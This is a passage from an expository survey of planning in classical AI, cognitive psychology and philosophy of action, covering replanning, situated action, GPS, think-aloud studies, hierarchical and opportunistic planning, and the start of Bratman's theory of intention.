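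This works only if the planner always returns a shortest plan. Otherwise, it could return a valid plan that starts with going to the shop when Ana is at home, and one that starts with going home when she is at the shop. Ana would then walk back and forth forever, always taking the first step of a valid plan.

Fixed sequences, like policies, can be large. Some classical problems require very long plans, and *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2014) reports that these cannot, in general, be compressed much.

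Whether the table is a plan is a separate question, and McDermott's criterion for answering it is where the table came from. He defines a robot's plan as the part of its controller that the robot itself designs or debugs, because doing so involves thinking about how alternatives would turn out. On this view, the five rules are Ana's plan if she worked them out that way. The same rules would not be a plan in a robot whose engineers had wired them in, and it is doubtful that a policy an agent learned purely by trial and error from rewards would be one either.

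### Replanning

A third option is to plan one course of events, watch how it goes and plan again if it fails. Georgeff and Lansky (1987) describe this as the usual arrangement, in which the planner finishes its plan before the system acts and regains control if an action does not have the desired effect. Ginsberg recommended a similar approach, in which an agent prepares for the reasonably likely contingencies and expects to replan for the others.

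Ana would set out with her five steps. If she found the machine empty, she would plan again from the bank, think of the station and carry on. Her chance of success would be 0.96, the same as with the contingent plan, and on four trips out of five she would never have to think about the station.

She does worse if she discovers the failure too late to repair it. Suppose the shop closes at noon, and she can't reach it in time if she has to walk from the bank to the station first. Then she needed to consider before leaving home that the machine might be empty, perhaps because she would have done better to start at the station. A contingent plan is worth the extra work when mistakes can't be reversed; otherwise, replanning takes little effort.

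A planner that resumes planning only after a failure can also miss opportunities, such as the bookseller having a stall outside the bank today. Agre and Chapman compared the method to "waiting for your car to hit something before bothering to change direction". McDermott's own system avoided some of this by planning continuously. Its simulated robot started on a default plan that already reacted to what it sensed, while the planner looked for improvements and swapped in a better version whenever it found one.

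### Plans as programs and plans as communication

Agre and Chapman objected to something that the methods so far have in common. They called it the plan-as-program view: a clever planner writes instructions, and a simple mechanism, the executive, carries them out to the letter. They gave four reasons for doubting it:

1. Constructing such plans is computationally intractable.
2. The world changes unpredictably, and a branch helps only with the changes that the planner foresaw.
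3. A simple executive needs every detail spelled out, which is impractical. Ready-made subplans help only if they work whatever the circumstances, and those are hard to write.
4. Somebody has to connect the words of the plan with the things in front of the agent. A planner can write PUT-ON(A, B), but the executive has to find out which block is A.

Their alternative was to treat a plan as communication, like directions from a friend. They tested the idea on the three blocks between Agre's flat in Boston and the subway. Three people who did not know the area all found the station from one sentence of directions. The directions were to cross Essex Street, which had no sign near the crossing, and to go "left up the hill", which was enough because they could see only one hill from there. The writer did not mention a fence that they had to walk round. He relied on them to see what he meant once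 they got there.

People following instructions in a video game did much the same. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other might go on to the next doorway first, or turn right to shoot a monster before turning left. Neither player regarded this as disobedience. Agre and Chapman treat a plan as one resource among others for deciding what to do, and they see using your own plan as much like using someone else's.

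In *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) proposed that agents act by improvisation rather than by plans that determine what they do. By improvisation he meant deciding afresh at every moment what to do now. He thought this was feasible because everyday life is almost wholly routine, so most of the reasoning is the same as it was a moment ago.

Agre and Chapman (1987) had already described a program, Pengi, that worked in this way. It played a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. Suppose no cube is in line with a bee, but the penguin can kick one sideways so that another cube stops it in line. A classical planner would produce four steps: go to the cube, kick it sideways, walk round it, and kick it at the bee. Pengi might make the same four moves without ever representing them as a sequence. It makes the first because it detects the arrangement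 of the cubes, and the last only because it detects a cube lined up with a bee.

So an agent without a plan can behave in an organised way, and an observer who sees only its moves cannot tell whether it has one. But Pengi does look ahead. It traces where a cube would slide, and its designers complained when others said that it did not anticipate the future. They had also designed its circuits by imagining common patterns of play, so some forethought went into Pengi before it played. It sometimes did silly things in positions they had not yet wired it to handle. They accepted that many activities require plans, and that a harder version of the game might be one of them.

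Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, reached a related view from anthropology while studying people trying to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. Her preface draws on an earlier anthropologist's contrast between two ways of navigating. European navigators chart a course and try to stay on it. The navigators of Truk, in the Pacific, set off towards an objective and respond to wind, waves and stars as they go. They can point to the objective at any moment but cannot describe their course. Suchman held that all action is fundamentally like that of the Trukese navigators, even when people have planned it. She saw plans as ways of talking about action, vague beforehand and made neater afterwards. She compared a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will be there to see it.

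### The planner's answer

In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) replied to the critics. Simon had helped to create the General Problem Solver, and he and Vera thought the critics had attacked a caricature. They wrote that plans are strategies that determine each action from current information about the situation, not specifications of fixed sequences.

In a later version of her work, Suchman argued that a canoeist plans a route through rapids but effectively abandons the plan once the current takes hold. Vera and Simon replied that anyone likely to have to abandon their plan would be foolish to set out. A good plan for the rapids includes both a route and ways to recover from deviations. Similarly, pilots spend hours in simulators learning strategies for situations they hope never to meet, so they have less planning to do in the air, though they need a plan just as much.

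This definition answers the second objection, at least where someone has foreseen the deviation, because a contingent plan or a policy is such a strategy. But it makes "plan" very broad. Pengi's circuits also determine each action from current information, so it is hard to see why they don't count as a plan, although Pengi's designers said that it had none. The definition also weakens the third objection, since a strategy can leave details open until they matter, as plans can in Bratman's account.

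The fourth objection is harder to answer. Vera and Simon reply that perception supplies the connection. The eyes and brain turn a complicated scene into a simple symbol, such as "the road curves to the left", and the strategy responds to that symbol. They concede that this takes an elaborate process, which AI researchers had simulated only with great difficulty. Agre and Chapman would call that process a large part of using a plan. A planner given Ana's errand receives "at-shop" as a fact that is either true or false, but Ana, coming round the corner, still has to work out which door is the bookseller's.

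## Cognitive psychology: planning as a way of solving problems

Psychologists took up planning to explain how knowledge leads to action. Edward Tolman held that a rat in a maze builds a kind of map of it. Edwin Guthrie objected that this left the rat "buried in thought", since having a map doesn't make an animal move. In *Images and Plans*, Miller, Galanter and Pribram accepted the objection and proposed that plans connect knowledge to action.

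They defined a Plan as any hierarchical process in an organism that can control the order of its operations, and they compared it to a computer program. Its basic unit is a loop they called test-operate-test-exit, or TOTE. In their example of hammering a nail, the carpenter checks whether the head is flush with the wood, strikes it if it isn't, checks again, and stops when it is. Striking consists of two smaller loops, one for lifting the hammer and one for bringing it down, so the process is hierarchical.

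The definition doesn't require forethought. Miller, Galanter and Pribram counted habits and skills as Plans, so Ana has a Plan even if she walks to the bank every Saturday without considering it. They also counted rough outlines. For example, someone may decide while brushing their teeth to answer letters after lunch, and work out the details only when they have a letter in hand. This breadth suited a book about how behaviour is organised in general, but it doesn't distinguish a person who works out what to do from one who has learned a routine. Newell and Simon asked, more narrowly, how people find a way to do something when they don't already know one.

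### The problem as the solver sees it

*Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell's account of their theory as it stood in 1970, distinguishes the task environment (the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it) from the problem space (the problem as a particular person represents it). A problem space contains a starting point, a way of recognising a solution, and operators, which are the actions or inferences the person thinks are available.

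*Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1988) describes two people who constructed different problem spaces from the same instructions. Three men weighing 200, 120 and 80 pounds want to cross a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. A nine-year-old girl, "Cathy", treated this as a puzzle about who sails where. A 60-year-old man treated it as arithmetic, reasoning that 400 pounds of men at 200 pounds per trip would take two trips. When the experimenter asked how the boat got back after the first trip, he supposed there was a system of ropes. He adopted a problem space like Cathy's only when the experimenter told him that someone had to row the boat back.

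A classical planner can't make this mistake, because someone else has already chosen its facts and actions. People have to choose their own, and a good choice can remove most of the work. Simon and Newell ask how to arrange a knockout tennis tournament for 109 players with the fewest matches. Each match eliminates one player and 108 players must be eliminated, so every draw takes 108 matches. Someone who notices this doesn't have to search through the possible draws, which would be hopeless.

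The points in a problem space also differ from classical states in that they are states of knowledge rather than complete descriptions of the world. A state of knowledge is what the solver knows about the problem and can recall within a fraction of a second.

The solver searches this space with limited speed and memory. According to Simon and Newell, people carry out essentially one mental process at a time, hold about seven symbols in short-term memory and need five or ten seconds to store a new one in long-term memory. Recordings of people thinking aloud suggest that they visit about ten states of knowledge a minute. At that rate, even a space of a few thousand states is too large to search exhaustively in practice.

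People have trouble with even small problem spaces. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver must move a stack of discs, largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another, moving one disc at a time and never placing a disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs there are 3ⁿ arrangements. Four discs give only 81, yet adults find the puzzle nontrivial, and most find five discs, with 243 arrangements, very difficult. A computer could list them all in an instant. A theory of human problem solving therefore has to explain how people manage with so little search.

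### Means-ends analysis and the General Problem Solver

Part of Newell and Simon's answer was means-ends analysis, in which the solver finds a difference between the present state and the goal and chooses an operator that reduces it. If the operator can't yet be used, making it usable becomes the next problem. Anderson, in *Problem Solving and Learning*, quotes an everyday example from their 1972 book. A father wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but his car won't start because it needs a new battery. A repair shop could fit one, but he has to tell the shop he needs it, so he looks for a telephone.

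The method can give either of two plans for Ana's errand. The difference between the start and the goal is that she doesn't yet have the book, and the operator that removes it is buying, which requires having cash and being at the shop. Dealing with the cash first gives the shortest plan, while dealing with her location first gives the six-step plan that begins with a wasted walk to the shop. The method therefore works best when the solver tackles the most important difference first.

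The General Problem Solver (GPS) was a program that used this method. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, write that its makers wanted a single system that could model human behaviour in many domains, after an earlier program that could only do logic. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, explains that the core of the program dealt only with objects, operators and differences in the abstract. For each kind of task, a separate part supplied the actual objects and operators and a table connecting each difference to the operators that might reduce it.

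The guide's sample problem is to turn R·(¬P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P)·R. Here · means "and", ∨ means "or", ⊃ means "implies" and ¬ means "not". Three rules are enough:

| Current expression | Difference from the goal | Rule that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| R·(¬P ⊃ Q) | the two halves are in the wrong order | A·B becomes B·A |
| (¬P ⊃ Q)·R | the left half has "implies" instead of "or" | A ⊃ B becomes ¬A ∨ B |
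| (P ∨ Q)·R | P and Q are in the wrong order | A ∨ B becomes B ∨ A |
| (Q ∨ P)·R | none | |

In the second step, ¬P ⊃ Q first becomes ¬¬P ∨ Q, and the two negations cancel.

GPS worked through such a problem by setting goals of three types. A goal to transform one expression into another led to a goal to reduce a difference between them, which led to a goal to apply a rule. If the rule didn't fit the expression, GPS set a further goal of changing the expression until it did. Some of these goals were not worth pursuing. For example, another rule produces "or" by turning ¬(¬A·¬B) into A ∨ B. To use it in the second step, GPS would first have had to turn "implies" into "and", which is no easier than turning it into "or".

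### Planning as one method among several

Everything GPS did in that example would count as planning in the classical sense, but its makers used the word more narrowly. In the foreword to the collection edited by Allen and colleagues, Nilsson recalls that in the early days of artificial intelligence a "planning method" meant simplifying a complex problem, solving the simpler version and using that solution as a guide to the original.

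In logic, the simplification was to ignore the connectives, the negation signs and the order of the letters. Suppose the task is to derive ¬(¬Q·P) from (R ⊃ ¬P)·(¬R ⊃ Q). Without these details, the task is to get from (PR)(QR) to (PQ). The simplified rules allow a two-step plan, which is to separate (PR) from (QR) and then join them through the letter they share, R, to get (PQ).

To carry out the plan, the solver puts the details back. Separating gives R ⊃ ¬P and ¬R ⊃ Q. These can't be joined as they stand, because the first doesn't end with ¬R, which the second begins with. But R ⊃ ¬P is equivalent to P ⊃ ¬R, which joins with ¬R ⊃ Q to give P ⊃ Q. This is another way of writing ¬(¬Q·P). The plan left out two rewriting steps, but it gave the solver something to aim for. With other expressions the plan might have failed, because the solver might have been unable to fix a detail it had ignored.

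The method does not help with the guide's sample problem, because the only things to change are the details it ignores. R(PQ) and (QP)R count as the same from the start. It would help Ana, who could ignore where things are, plan to "withdraw, then buy", and add the walks afterwards.

Newell's guide describes four methods that GPS-2-2 used to pursue its goals. Planning is not among them, so the program could solve problems without planning, as its makers understood the word. Nilsson writes that around 1970 he and his colleagues at SRI began to use "plan" in its more usual sense of a detailed programme of action. The terms "planning" and "problem solving" later merged. Sacerdoti's *Automatic Problem Solving* describes "automatic planning" as a more casual name for automatic problem solving.

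### Matching a program to a person

A program offered as a theory of human thought should not only return valid plans but also perform worse on the problems people find hard. If it never failed, that would count against it.

Newell and colleagues had applied this standard to the Logic Theorist, the program that came before GPS. They gave it 52 theorems in the order of a well-known textbook, and it proved 38. It was not complete, in the terms used for classical planners, because it had no guarantee of finding a proof and gave up after a while if it didn't. Its success also depended on what it had already proved. It proved one theorem in about ten seconds with all the earlier theorems in memory, failed without them, and took 15 minutes with just one of them as a hint. Newell and colleagues pointed out that people are similarly sensitive to hints and to the order of problems.

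Critics could reply that a program may get the same results as a person in a different way. Newell and colleagues answered that a mechanism known to be sufficient is strong evidence when the only alternatives anyone has specified are exhaustive searches that would take hundreds or thousands of years. By 1970, Simon and Newell took the stricter view that such programs explain human problem solving only to the extent that they use the same processes as people.

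They recorded people thinking aloud and compared their words with the steps of a program. VanLehn does this for Cathy's river problem. His simulation uses means-ends analysis with two rules of thumb, one to get as many men across as possible and one to get as much weight across as possible. It first sends over the two lighter men. It then selects the heaviest man to cross, finds that the boat is on the wrong bank and sets the goal of bringing it back. At this point Cathy names the heaviest man, hesitates, and says that she can't do it because someone has to sail the boat back. The remaining trips are the same for both. The match is close, but VanLehn could choose the rules knowing what Cathy had said, and a two-minute recording of one child is a weak test of them.

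The order in which people work through another puzzle is better evidence, because it can be worked out from the task. In DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, each letter stands for a different digit, and D is 5. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits, so trying them all at five a minute would take weeks, yet many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less. A solver who always works on the column with the fewest unknowns gets T = 0 from the right-hand column, since 5 + 5 = 10, and then E = 9, R = 7, A = 4, L = 8 and G = 1 without guessing. According to Simon and Newell, everyone who solved the puzzle assigned the digits in roughly this order. They took this as evidence that people work step by step with a small memory, because this method leaves little to remember. But the order mostly reflects the structure of the puzzle, and Simon and Newell acknowledged that when people adapt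 well to a task, their behaviour reveals more about the task than about them.

The solver's limitations are easier to see when people don't use the best available method. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess players follow one line of moves with few branches, return to the starting position and follow another. Simon and Newell describe a program for finding checkmates that keeps a list of all the positions it has reached and always continues from the most promising. This method seemed a good deal more efficient. The rules of chess don't prevent players from searching this way, so the likely reason they don't is that they can't remember all those positions.

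This way of working did not become standard. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, argues that researchers who inferred strategies from think-aloud recordings had no systematic way to combine data from many people, and that the search for general problem-solving strategies failed. Anderson adds that the same person may solve the same problem differently on different occasions. A theorist can allow for this by writing a separate program for each person, but then it is difficult to generalize about people.

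### Several ways to make the same moves

The Tower of Hanoi shows why psychologists could not rely on solutions alone. With three discs, numbered from the smallest, and pegs A, B and C, the shortest way to move the stack from A to C takes seven moves:

1. Disc 1 to C
2. Disc 2 to B
3. Disc 1 to B
4. Disc 3 to C
5. Disc 1 to A
6. Disc 2 to C
7. Disc 1 to C

Simon (1975), in *The Functional Equivalence of Problem Solving Skills*, analysed several strategies that produce the same moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. One solver might reason from the goal. Disc 3 has to get to C, so disc 2 must first go to B, so disc 1 must go to C. This solver has to remember what each move was for. Another might look at the pegs before every move, find the largest disc that is out of place and work out what is blocking it. That takes less memory, because the pegs show how far the solver has got.

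A third solver could follow a rule without considering the goal until the end. On every odd-numbered move, the solver shifts disc 1 to the next peg in the cycle A, C, B, A. On every even-numbered move, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve disc 1. For three discs, this produces the seven moves above, which a fourth solver could have memorized.

All four produce a valid plan and have a Plan in the sense of Miller, Galanter and Pribram, but only the first two work out what to do from the goal. Someone who sees only the finished tower, or even the complete list of moves, can't tell which kind of solver produced it.

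Timing can help distinguish these solvers. A solver who uses means-ends analysis should pause longest before the first move, when two subgoals have to be set up, and more briefly before the third and fifth moves, when disc 1 is in the way again. A solver who recites a list has no such reason to pause. Anderson reports an experiment with a colleague in which the time people took over a move correlated strongly with the number of subgoals they had to set before it. Another test is to start from a scrambled arrangement. This makes the memorised list useless and the rule about disc 1 unreliable, but the first two solvers can carry on as before.

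### Measuring how far ahead people look

Recent studies fit programs to large numbers of choices, which partly addresses Ohlsson's complaint about combining data. Liu and colleagues cite several of these studies as part of a large body of research that models human planning as approximate search.

In *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden and colleagues studied a game similar to noughts and crosses. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers' program scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row. It looks further ahead along the sequences of moves that seem best, discards moves that seem much worse, and sometimes misses a pattern, as people do. The researchers fitted its settings to each player's choices and then measured how many moves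 ahead the fitted program looked.

More experienced players looked further ahead, both in the laboratory and in data from more than a million people who played the game on their phones. They also remembered positions more accurately. Planning depth here is a property of the program that best imitates a player, so the accuracy of the measurement depends on how well the program models that player. To test the program more thoroughly than moves alone would allow, the researchers also compared it with players' response times and eye movements.

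Ho and colleagues (2022) asked what people include in the problem space to begin with. In *People Construct Simplified Mental Representations to Plan*, they showed participants mazes with several obstacles, had them find a route to a goal, and asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. They proposed that people choose a simplified representation *c* with a high value of

*V*(*c*) = *U*(*c*) − *C*(*c*),

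where *U*(*c*) is how well the plan based on *c* would work in the real maze and *C*(*c*) is the cost of keeping *c* in mind, which rises with the number of obstacles it includes. An obstacle that would not affect the route adds to the cost and brings no benefit, so people should leave it out. Participants did report more awareness of the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include.

This resembles the planning method in GPS, except that people may never put the missing details back. Someone who leaves out an obstacle that matters will produce an invalid plan. On the classical definition, that person has failed to solve the problem, but on this theory they may still have planned well if the effort of keeping every obstacle in mind would have outweighed the harm of an occasional mistake.

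Collins and colleagues (2025) studied how people reason about games they have no experience of. More than 1,000 participants judged or played games from a set of 121 board games, nearly all of which were new to them. Some judged how fair or fun a game would be without having played it. The program that best matched participants' judgements and moves simulated a few short games without deep search, choosing moves by simple aims such as extending its own row or blocking the opponent's. Programs designed to play like experts matched them less well. Together with the results from four-in-a-row, this suggests that looking many moves ahead is largely a skill people learn for a particular game, and that beginners can make sensible choices with very little of it.

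## How people build plans: from the top down or as opportunities arise

A person planning a day can start with a rough outline and fill in the details later, or start with whatever detail is easiest to decide and let the outline emerge. In the 1970s AI researchers wrote planning programs that worked in the first way, and several psychologists described human planning in much the same terms. Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth, researchers at the RAND Corporation, thought that people often plan in a way closer to the second.

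### Working down from an outline

Cohen (1982), in *Planning and Problem Solving*, points out that "hierarchical" can mean two things. In the looser sense, it means that a plan has parts within parts, as nearly every plan does. For example, Ana goes to the bank to get cash, which she needs to buy a book. In the stricter sense, a hierarchical planner also makes several versions of the same plan, the first one rough and the last detailed enough to carry out. STRIPS made only one version, so it was not hierarchical in the stricter sense.

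In Cohen's example, the first version of a plan to buy a piano has three steps, which are to locate a piano, get money and buy the piano. A later version adds driving to the store and choosing a piano. Leaving these details until later saves work, because a planner that can't find a way to get the money can give up before looking for a route to the store. The General Problem Solver's planning method, which solved a simplified logic problem first, was an early form of this idea.

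A strict hierarchical planner starts with an outline and finishes the whole plan at each level of detail before it begins the next. A less strict one also finishes the outline first, but may then work out one part in full while the others are still rough.

The best-known planner of this kind was NOAH, which Earl Sacerdoti wrote at SRI. In *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, Sacerdoti (1975) represented a plan as a partial ordering, which can leave actions unordered, as in the search through unfinished plans described earlier. Cohen illustrates the advantage with the job of painting a ladder and a ceiling. If a planner arbitrarily puts the ladder first, the ladder will be wet when it is needed for the ceiling, and the planner will have to go back and change the order. NOAH left the order open until it had a reason to choose, which it looked for with procedures called critics that checked the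 plan for conflicts between its parts.

NOAH was part of a project to build a computer consultant for novices. Tate (1976), in *Project Planning Using a Hierarchic Non-linear Planner*, describes how NOAH divided the assembly of an air compressor into smaller tasks for an apprentice. NOAH relied on people to specify, in a special language, which smaller tasks made up each large one (Daniel, 1982).

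Later researchers developed this approach into hierarchical task networks. A planner of this type receives one or more tasks and a set of methods, each of which replaces a task with smaller ones. Suppose Ana also has a stamped letter to post before she goes home. The planner could start with two tasks in no particular order, getting the book and posting the letter, and use these methods:

| Task | Smaller tasks |
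|---|---|
| get the book | get cash, then pay for the book |
| get cash | go to the bank, then withdraw |
| pay for the book | go to the shop, then buy |
| post the letter | go to the postbox, then post |

The planner replaces tasks until only actions are left, and then checks for conflicts. If Ana walked to the postbox between reaching the bank and withdrawing money, she would no longer be at the bank to withdraw it, so the two actions at each stop have to stay together. The bank has to come before the shop. The postbox can come before, between or after them, so the planner can leave its place in the order open. Tate (1977), in *Generating Project Networks*, followed the same principle, putting one action before another only if the first makes the second possible or would otherwise interfere with it.

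In a hierarchical task network, a sequence of actions counts as a solution only if the methods can produce it. If the only method for getting the book is to pay for it, the planner will never have Ana borrow a copy from her neighbour, even if borrowing is among the available actions. In the classical problem, borrowing would also count as a solution, provided she ended up at home with the book.

### Thirty plans for a day of errands

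Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Cognitive Processes in Planning*, define planning as "the predetermination of a course of action aimed at achieving a ...". They treat it as the first of two stages. The second, which they call control, consists of monitoring the plan and adjusting it while carrying it out.

They asked five people to think aloud while planning errands in an imaginary town, and collected thirty recordings over six versions of the task. In the version they published, it is 11 o'clock and the participant has just left a health club. The participant has to collect their car from a garage by 5:30 and would like to see a film, which starts at 1, 3 or 5. They also have ten other errands, including lunch with a friend, and the list is longer than anyone could reasonably expect to finish. Participants could use a map of the town throughout.

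Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth describe each decision by its place on two dimensions. One is time, since a decision may concern the beginning, middle or end of the day. The other is abstraction, which has four levels:

| Level | What the person decides | Example from the recording |
|---|---|---|
| outcomes | which errands to do | do the important ones |
| designs | the general shape of the route | do the errands in the southeast together |
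| procedures | the order of the errands | see the film, then collect the car |
| operations | the way from one errand to the next | cut through the department store |

The participant, a college graduate, began by sorting the errands into "primary" and "secondary" ones. A hierarchical planner would then have worked out the shape of the route, but the participant asked which errand was closest to the health club, a question about order. While checking distances, they noticed that several errands were in the southeast of the town and decided to head that way, which was a move up to the level of designs. They then saw a cinema near the garage and jumped to the end of the day, scheduling the film just before picking up the car. Finally, they returned to the beginning of the day and chose the vet as the first stop.

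The experimenter then mentioned that the participant had overlooked a restaurant and a flower shop nearby. The participant divided the town into a northwest and a southeast part and decided to do the northwest errands before lunch. They had planned as far as the flower shop and the grocery when they realised they would have to carry the vegetables around all day. "Groceries rot," they said, so they moved the grocery to the end of the day and went back to the original idea of heading southeast.

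They then imagined taking a shortcut through the department store, which put them close to the newsstand, so they added a gardening magazine that they had classed as secondary. Next they remembered that the appliance store, a primary errand, was far to the north. They planned to go there, ignoring the southeast for now, and to buy a dog toy on the way. By early afternoon in the plan, they had only the film and the vegetables left, with an hour to fill. They decided that vegetables "don't really perish like ice cream" after all, and planned to buy them before the film.

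The participant's timetable has every errand done by 5:05, with 25 minutes to spare before the film. The participant reaches the flower shop at 11:05, allows ten minutes there and leaves at 11:10, but the spare time would have covered this five-minute mistake.

### Specialists and a blackboard

To explain this jumping about, Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth adapted the design of Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech. Their model consists of many "specialists", which are rules with a condition and an action. All of them read from and write to one shared record, the blackboard, and they affect one another only through what is written there. The blackboard has five areas, or planes:

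- The plan plane holds decisions about what to do, at the four levels in the table.
- The plan-abstraction plane holds decisions about what kind of action would be useful, such as doing the closest errand next.
- The knowledge-base plane holds observations, for example that the vet is close to the health club.
- The meta-plan plane holds decisions about how to approach the problem and what would make a plan good enough.
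- The executive plane holds decisions about which part of the problem to work on next.

Barbara Hayes-Roth (1981), in *A Cognitive Science Approach To Improving Planning*, explains that the model runs in cycles. On each cycle, the blackboard may satisfy the conditions of several specialists. The model selects one, which adds its decision to the blackboard, and this may satisfy the conditions of others on the next cycle. It favours specialists that write in the area currently receiving attention and those whose conditions were met most recently. The process ends when the plan is complete and meets the person's criteria.

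In the move to the southeast, the outline comes from work on details, without any earlier instruction to look for one. The participant is comparing distances, which requires finding each errand on the map. A specialist that looks for patterns records that some of the errands are close together. That record satisfies the condition of a second specialist, which suggests organising the plan around the group, and a third writes the new design on the plan plane.

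Much of this reconstruction goes beyond what the participant said. It breaks the remark "We are now at the health club" into four decisions, but the participant expressed only the last. It lists the southeast group as the cinema, the watch repair shop and the bookshop, but the participant explained the idea a moment later by naming a grocery, the watch repair shop, a cinema and a luxury apartment. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth called their model "largely speculative" and offered it as a framework for research.

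They also turned it into a LISP program with about fifty specialists. According to Hayes-Roth, the program produced plans and planning records similar to those of people, and varied its strategy as people did. This shows that a system of specialists can generate such behaviour. But the researchers could choose the rules after studying what people had said, as with VanLehn's simulation of Cathy's river problem.

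### Whether a top-down planner could leave the same record

A hierarchical planner also returns to a higher level when it finds that its outline will not work. A record of its decisions would then show it moving from details back to the outline, much as the participant did with the groceries. The participant had a two-part outline, found a problem while filling in the first part, and went back to a different outline. The earlier change, after the experimenter's remark, is also easy to explain without specialists, since any sensible planner would reconsider on receiving new information.

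Backtracking follows a failure, but two of the jumps did not. Nothing had gone wrong when the participant first noticed the group of errands in the southeast, and there was no earlier outline of the route to return to. Nothing had gone wrong when the shortcut led past the newsstand, either. That choice of streets changed the list of errands, which a hierarchical planner would have settled before looking at streets. These two jumps are the best evidence in the published recording for the opportunistic model. A defender of the hierarchical model could still argue that the participant had silently formed an outline, which a think-aloud recording can't rule out.

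It is harder to know how far the result generalises. The thirty recordings came from only five people, so they are not independent cases. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth chose the published one partly because it illustrated their points well, though they considered it representative. The task also encourages opportunism, because there are too many errands to finish, most can be done in any order, and a map shows at a glance which ones are close together.

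Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth cite a 1977 study by Richard Byrne in which people planned dinner menus. The participants seemed to choose the type of dinner first, then the courses, then the main dishes and finally what to serve with them, as the hierarchical model predicts. Menus have a conventional outline to follow, whereas people planning errands have to find one.

The two researchers concluded that both models could be right. In their framework, "outline first, then refine" is a strategy that a person can write on the meta-plan plane, and someone who follows it strictly will plan from the top down. This reconciliation is sensible, but it makes the opportunistic model hard to refute, because the model then allows nearly any order of decisions. Evidence can instead show when people use each strategy.

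### Expertise and the structure of the task

Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth suggested that people plan from the top down when a problem is familiar and not too complicated. Their evidence on experts was mixed. Other researchers had observed an experienced molecular geneticist planning experiments, and the geneticist used chance observations far more than they had expected. Top-down methods were by then popular in programming, but people recommended them as a discipline, so their popularity doesn't show how programmers think when left to themselves. An account of the PDP-11 computer's design describes specialists working on separate parts without systematic coordination, but a group of people is at most an analogy for one mind.

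In later work, Hayes-Roth compared people who planned errands well with people who planned them poorly. The good planners made more abstract decisions, while the others worked mostly on details. The good planners also shifted their attention more often between kinds of decision and between parts of the day. Skill was therefore associated with both having an outline and being willing to depart from it. The researchers had sorted people's statements by the areas of their own blackboard model, which may have favoured that model. Hayes-Roth also noted that opportunistic planning takes extra time and can lead people down unproductive paths.

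In *Observing Machinists' Planning Methods*, Caroline Hayes (1987) studied how machinists plan the cutting of metal parts. She collected 26 think-aloud recordings from two machinists, each with more than 15 years' experience. This work is difficult because one cut can spoil the conditions for another. For example, if a machinist cuts a sloping face first, the vice may no longer grip the block firmly enough for cutting a slot.

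The experts looked for such conflicts before they planned anything else. They grouped the cuts they could make with the same side facing up, and worked out which groups had to come before others. Separately, they planned how to make the sides of the block smooth and square, a procedure that hardly varies from part to part. Then they merged the two plans and checked the result. Novices with less than two years' experience could not spot the conflicts, even in a finished plan.

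Hayes wrote a program that used the main steps of this method, and compared its plans for three parts with those of three apprentices and a machinist with five years' experience. Two senior machinists ranked the plans without knowing who had made them, and on average they ranked the program's highest. One of them called one of its plans almost perfect, but that plan used a rule the program had taken from him, so his praise is weaker evidence of the program's ability.

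The machinists' method only partly fits either model. It has a regular order of stages, but it starts from awkward details of the part and builds the outline around them. Like NOAH, the machinists fixed the order of two steps only when they had a reason to. Their approach suits a task in which the steps interfere with one another. Hayes-Roth similarly found that when many errands had fixed times, people would have done better to start from those times, but most did not seem to know that strategy.

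### Whether refinement belongs in the definition

Working from an outline down to the details is better regarded as one style of planning, which suits some tasks and some people, than as a requirement. A definition that required it would include Byrne's menu planners but exclude the machinists and the participant with the errands, even though the machinists produced plans that worked and the participant produced a timetable that anyone could check. Hierarchical task networks require the finished plan to break down in an approved way, but a planner could still find the actions in any order and work out afterwards how they fit the methods.

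The participant also added errands to the list while planning, whereas the classical definition fixes the goal in advance. One could still write the task as a single classical problem, with the garage's deadline as a requirement and the optional errands as preferences. Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth instead allow planning to include deciding on the goal, which makes their definition broader than the classical one.

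It is less clear whether they require commitment. A later paper, *Modeling Planning as an Incremental, Opportunistic Process* (Hayes-Roth, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1979), calls planning "the process of formulating an intended course of action". But the participants were never going to run these errands, so "intended" can't mean that they had resolved to run them.

The Hayes-Roths' boundary between planning and control is also difficult to apply to opportunities. The participant noticed the newsstand while imagining the walk, which their definition counts as part of planning. If Ana noticed a second-hand copy of her book while actually walking to the bank, that would be part of control, although they expected the same blackboard to serve for both. Hammond (1989), in *Opportunistic Memory*, describes a model for cases like Ana's, in which an agent stores the goals it can't yet achieve and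 takes them up again when it sees something relevant.

Whether people plan from the top down or as opportunities arise, their decisions constrain one another before they act. The participant moved the grocery to the end of the day because an early visit would leave hours still to go in the day, so grouping the northwest errands was no longer worthwhile. Picturing the same errands one after another, without letting any affect the rest, would be imagining the day but not yet planning it.

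## Philosophy of action: plans as commitments

In Bratman's sense of the word, the participants in the Hayes-Roths' errand-planning study had no plan to visit the vet or buy the vegetables, because they had not settled on doing either. His planning theory explains what it is to be settled on an action and why people need to be. He developed it against the view that desires and beliefs are enough to explain action.

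### Intending as wanting and believing

Suppose a man raises his arm to signal for a cab. He wants to signal, and he believes that raising his arm will do it. In the 1960s the philosopher Donald Davidson held that the man acts intentionally because his movement is related in the right way to this desire and belief, and that no separate state of intending is needed. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, calls this the desire-belief model.

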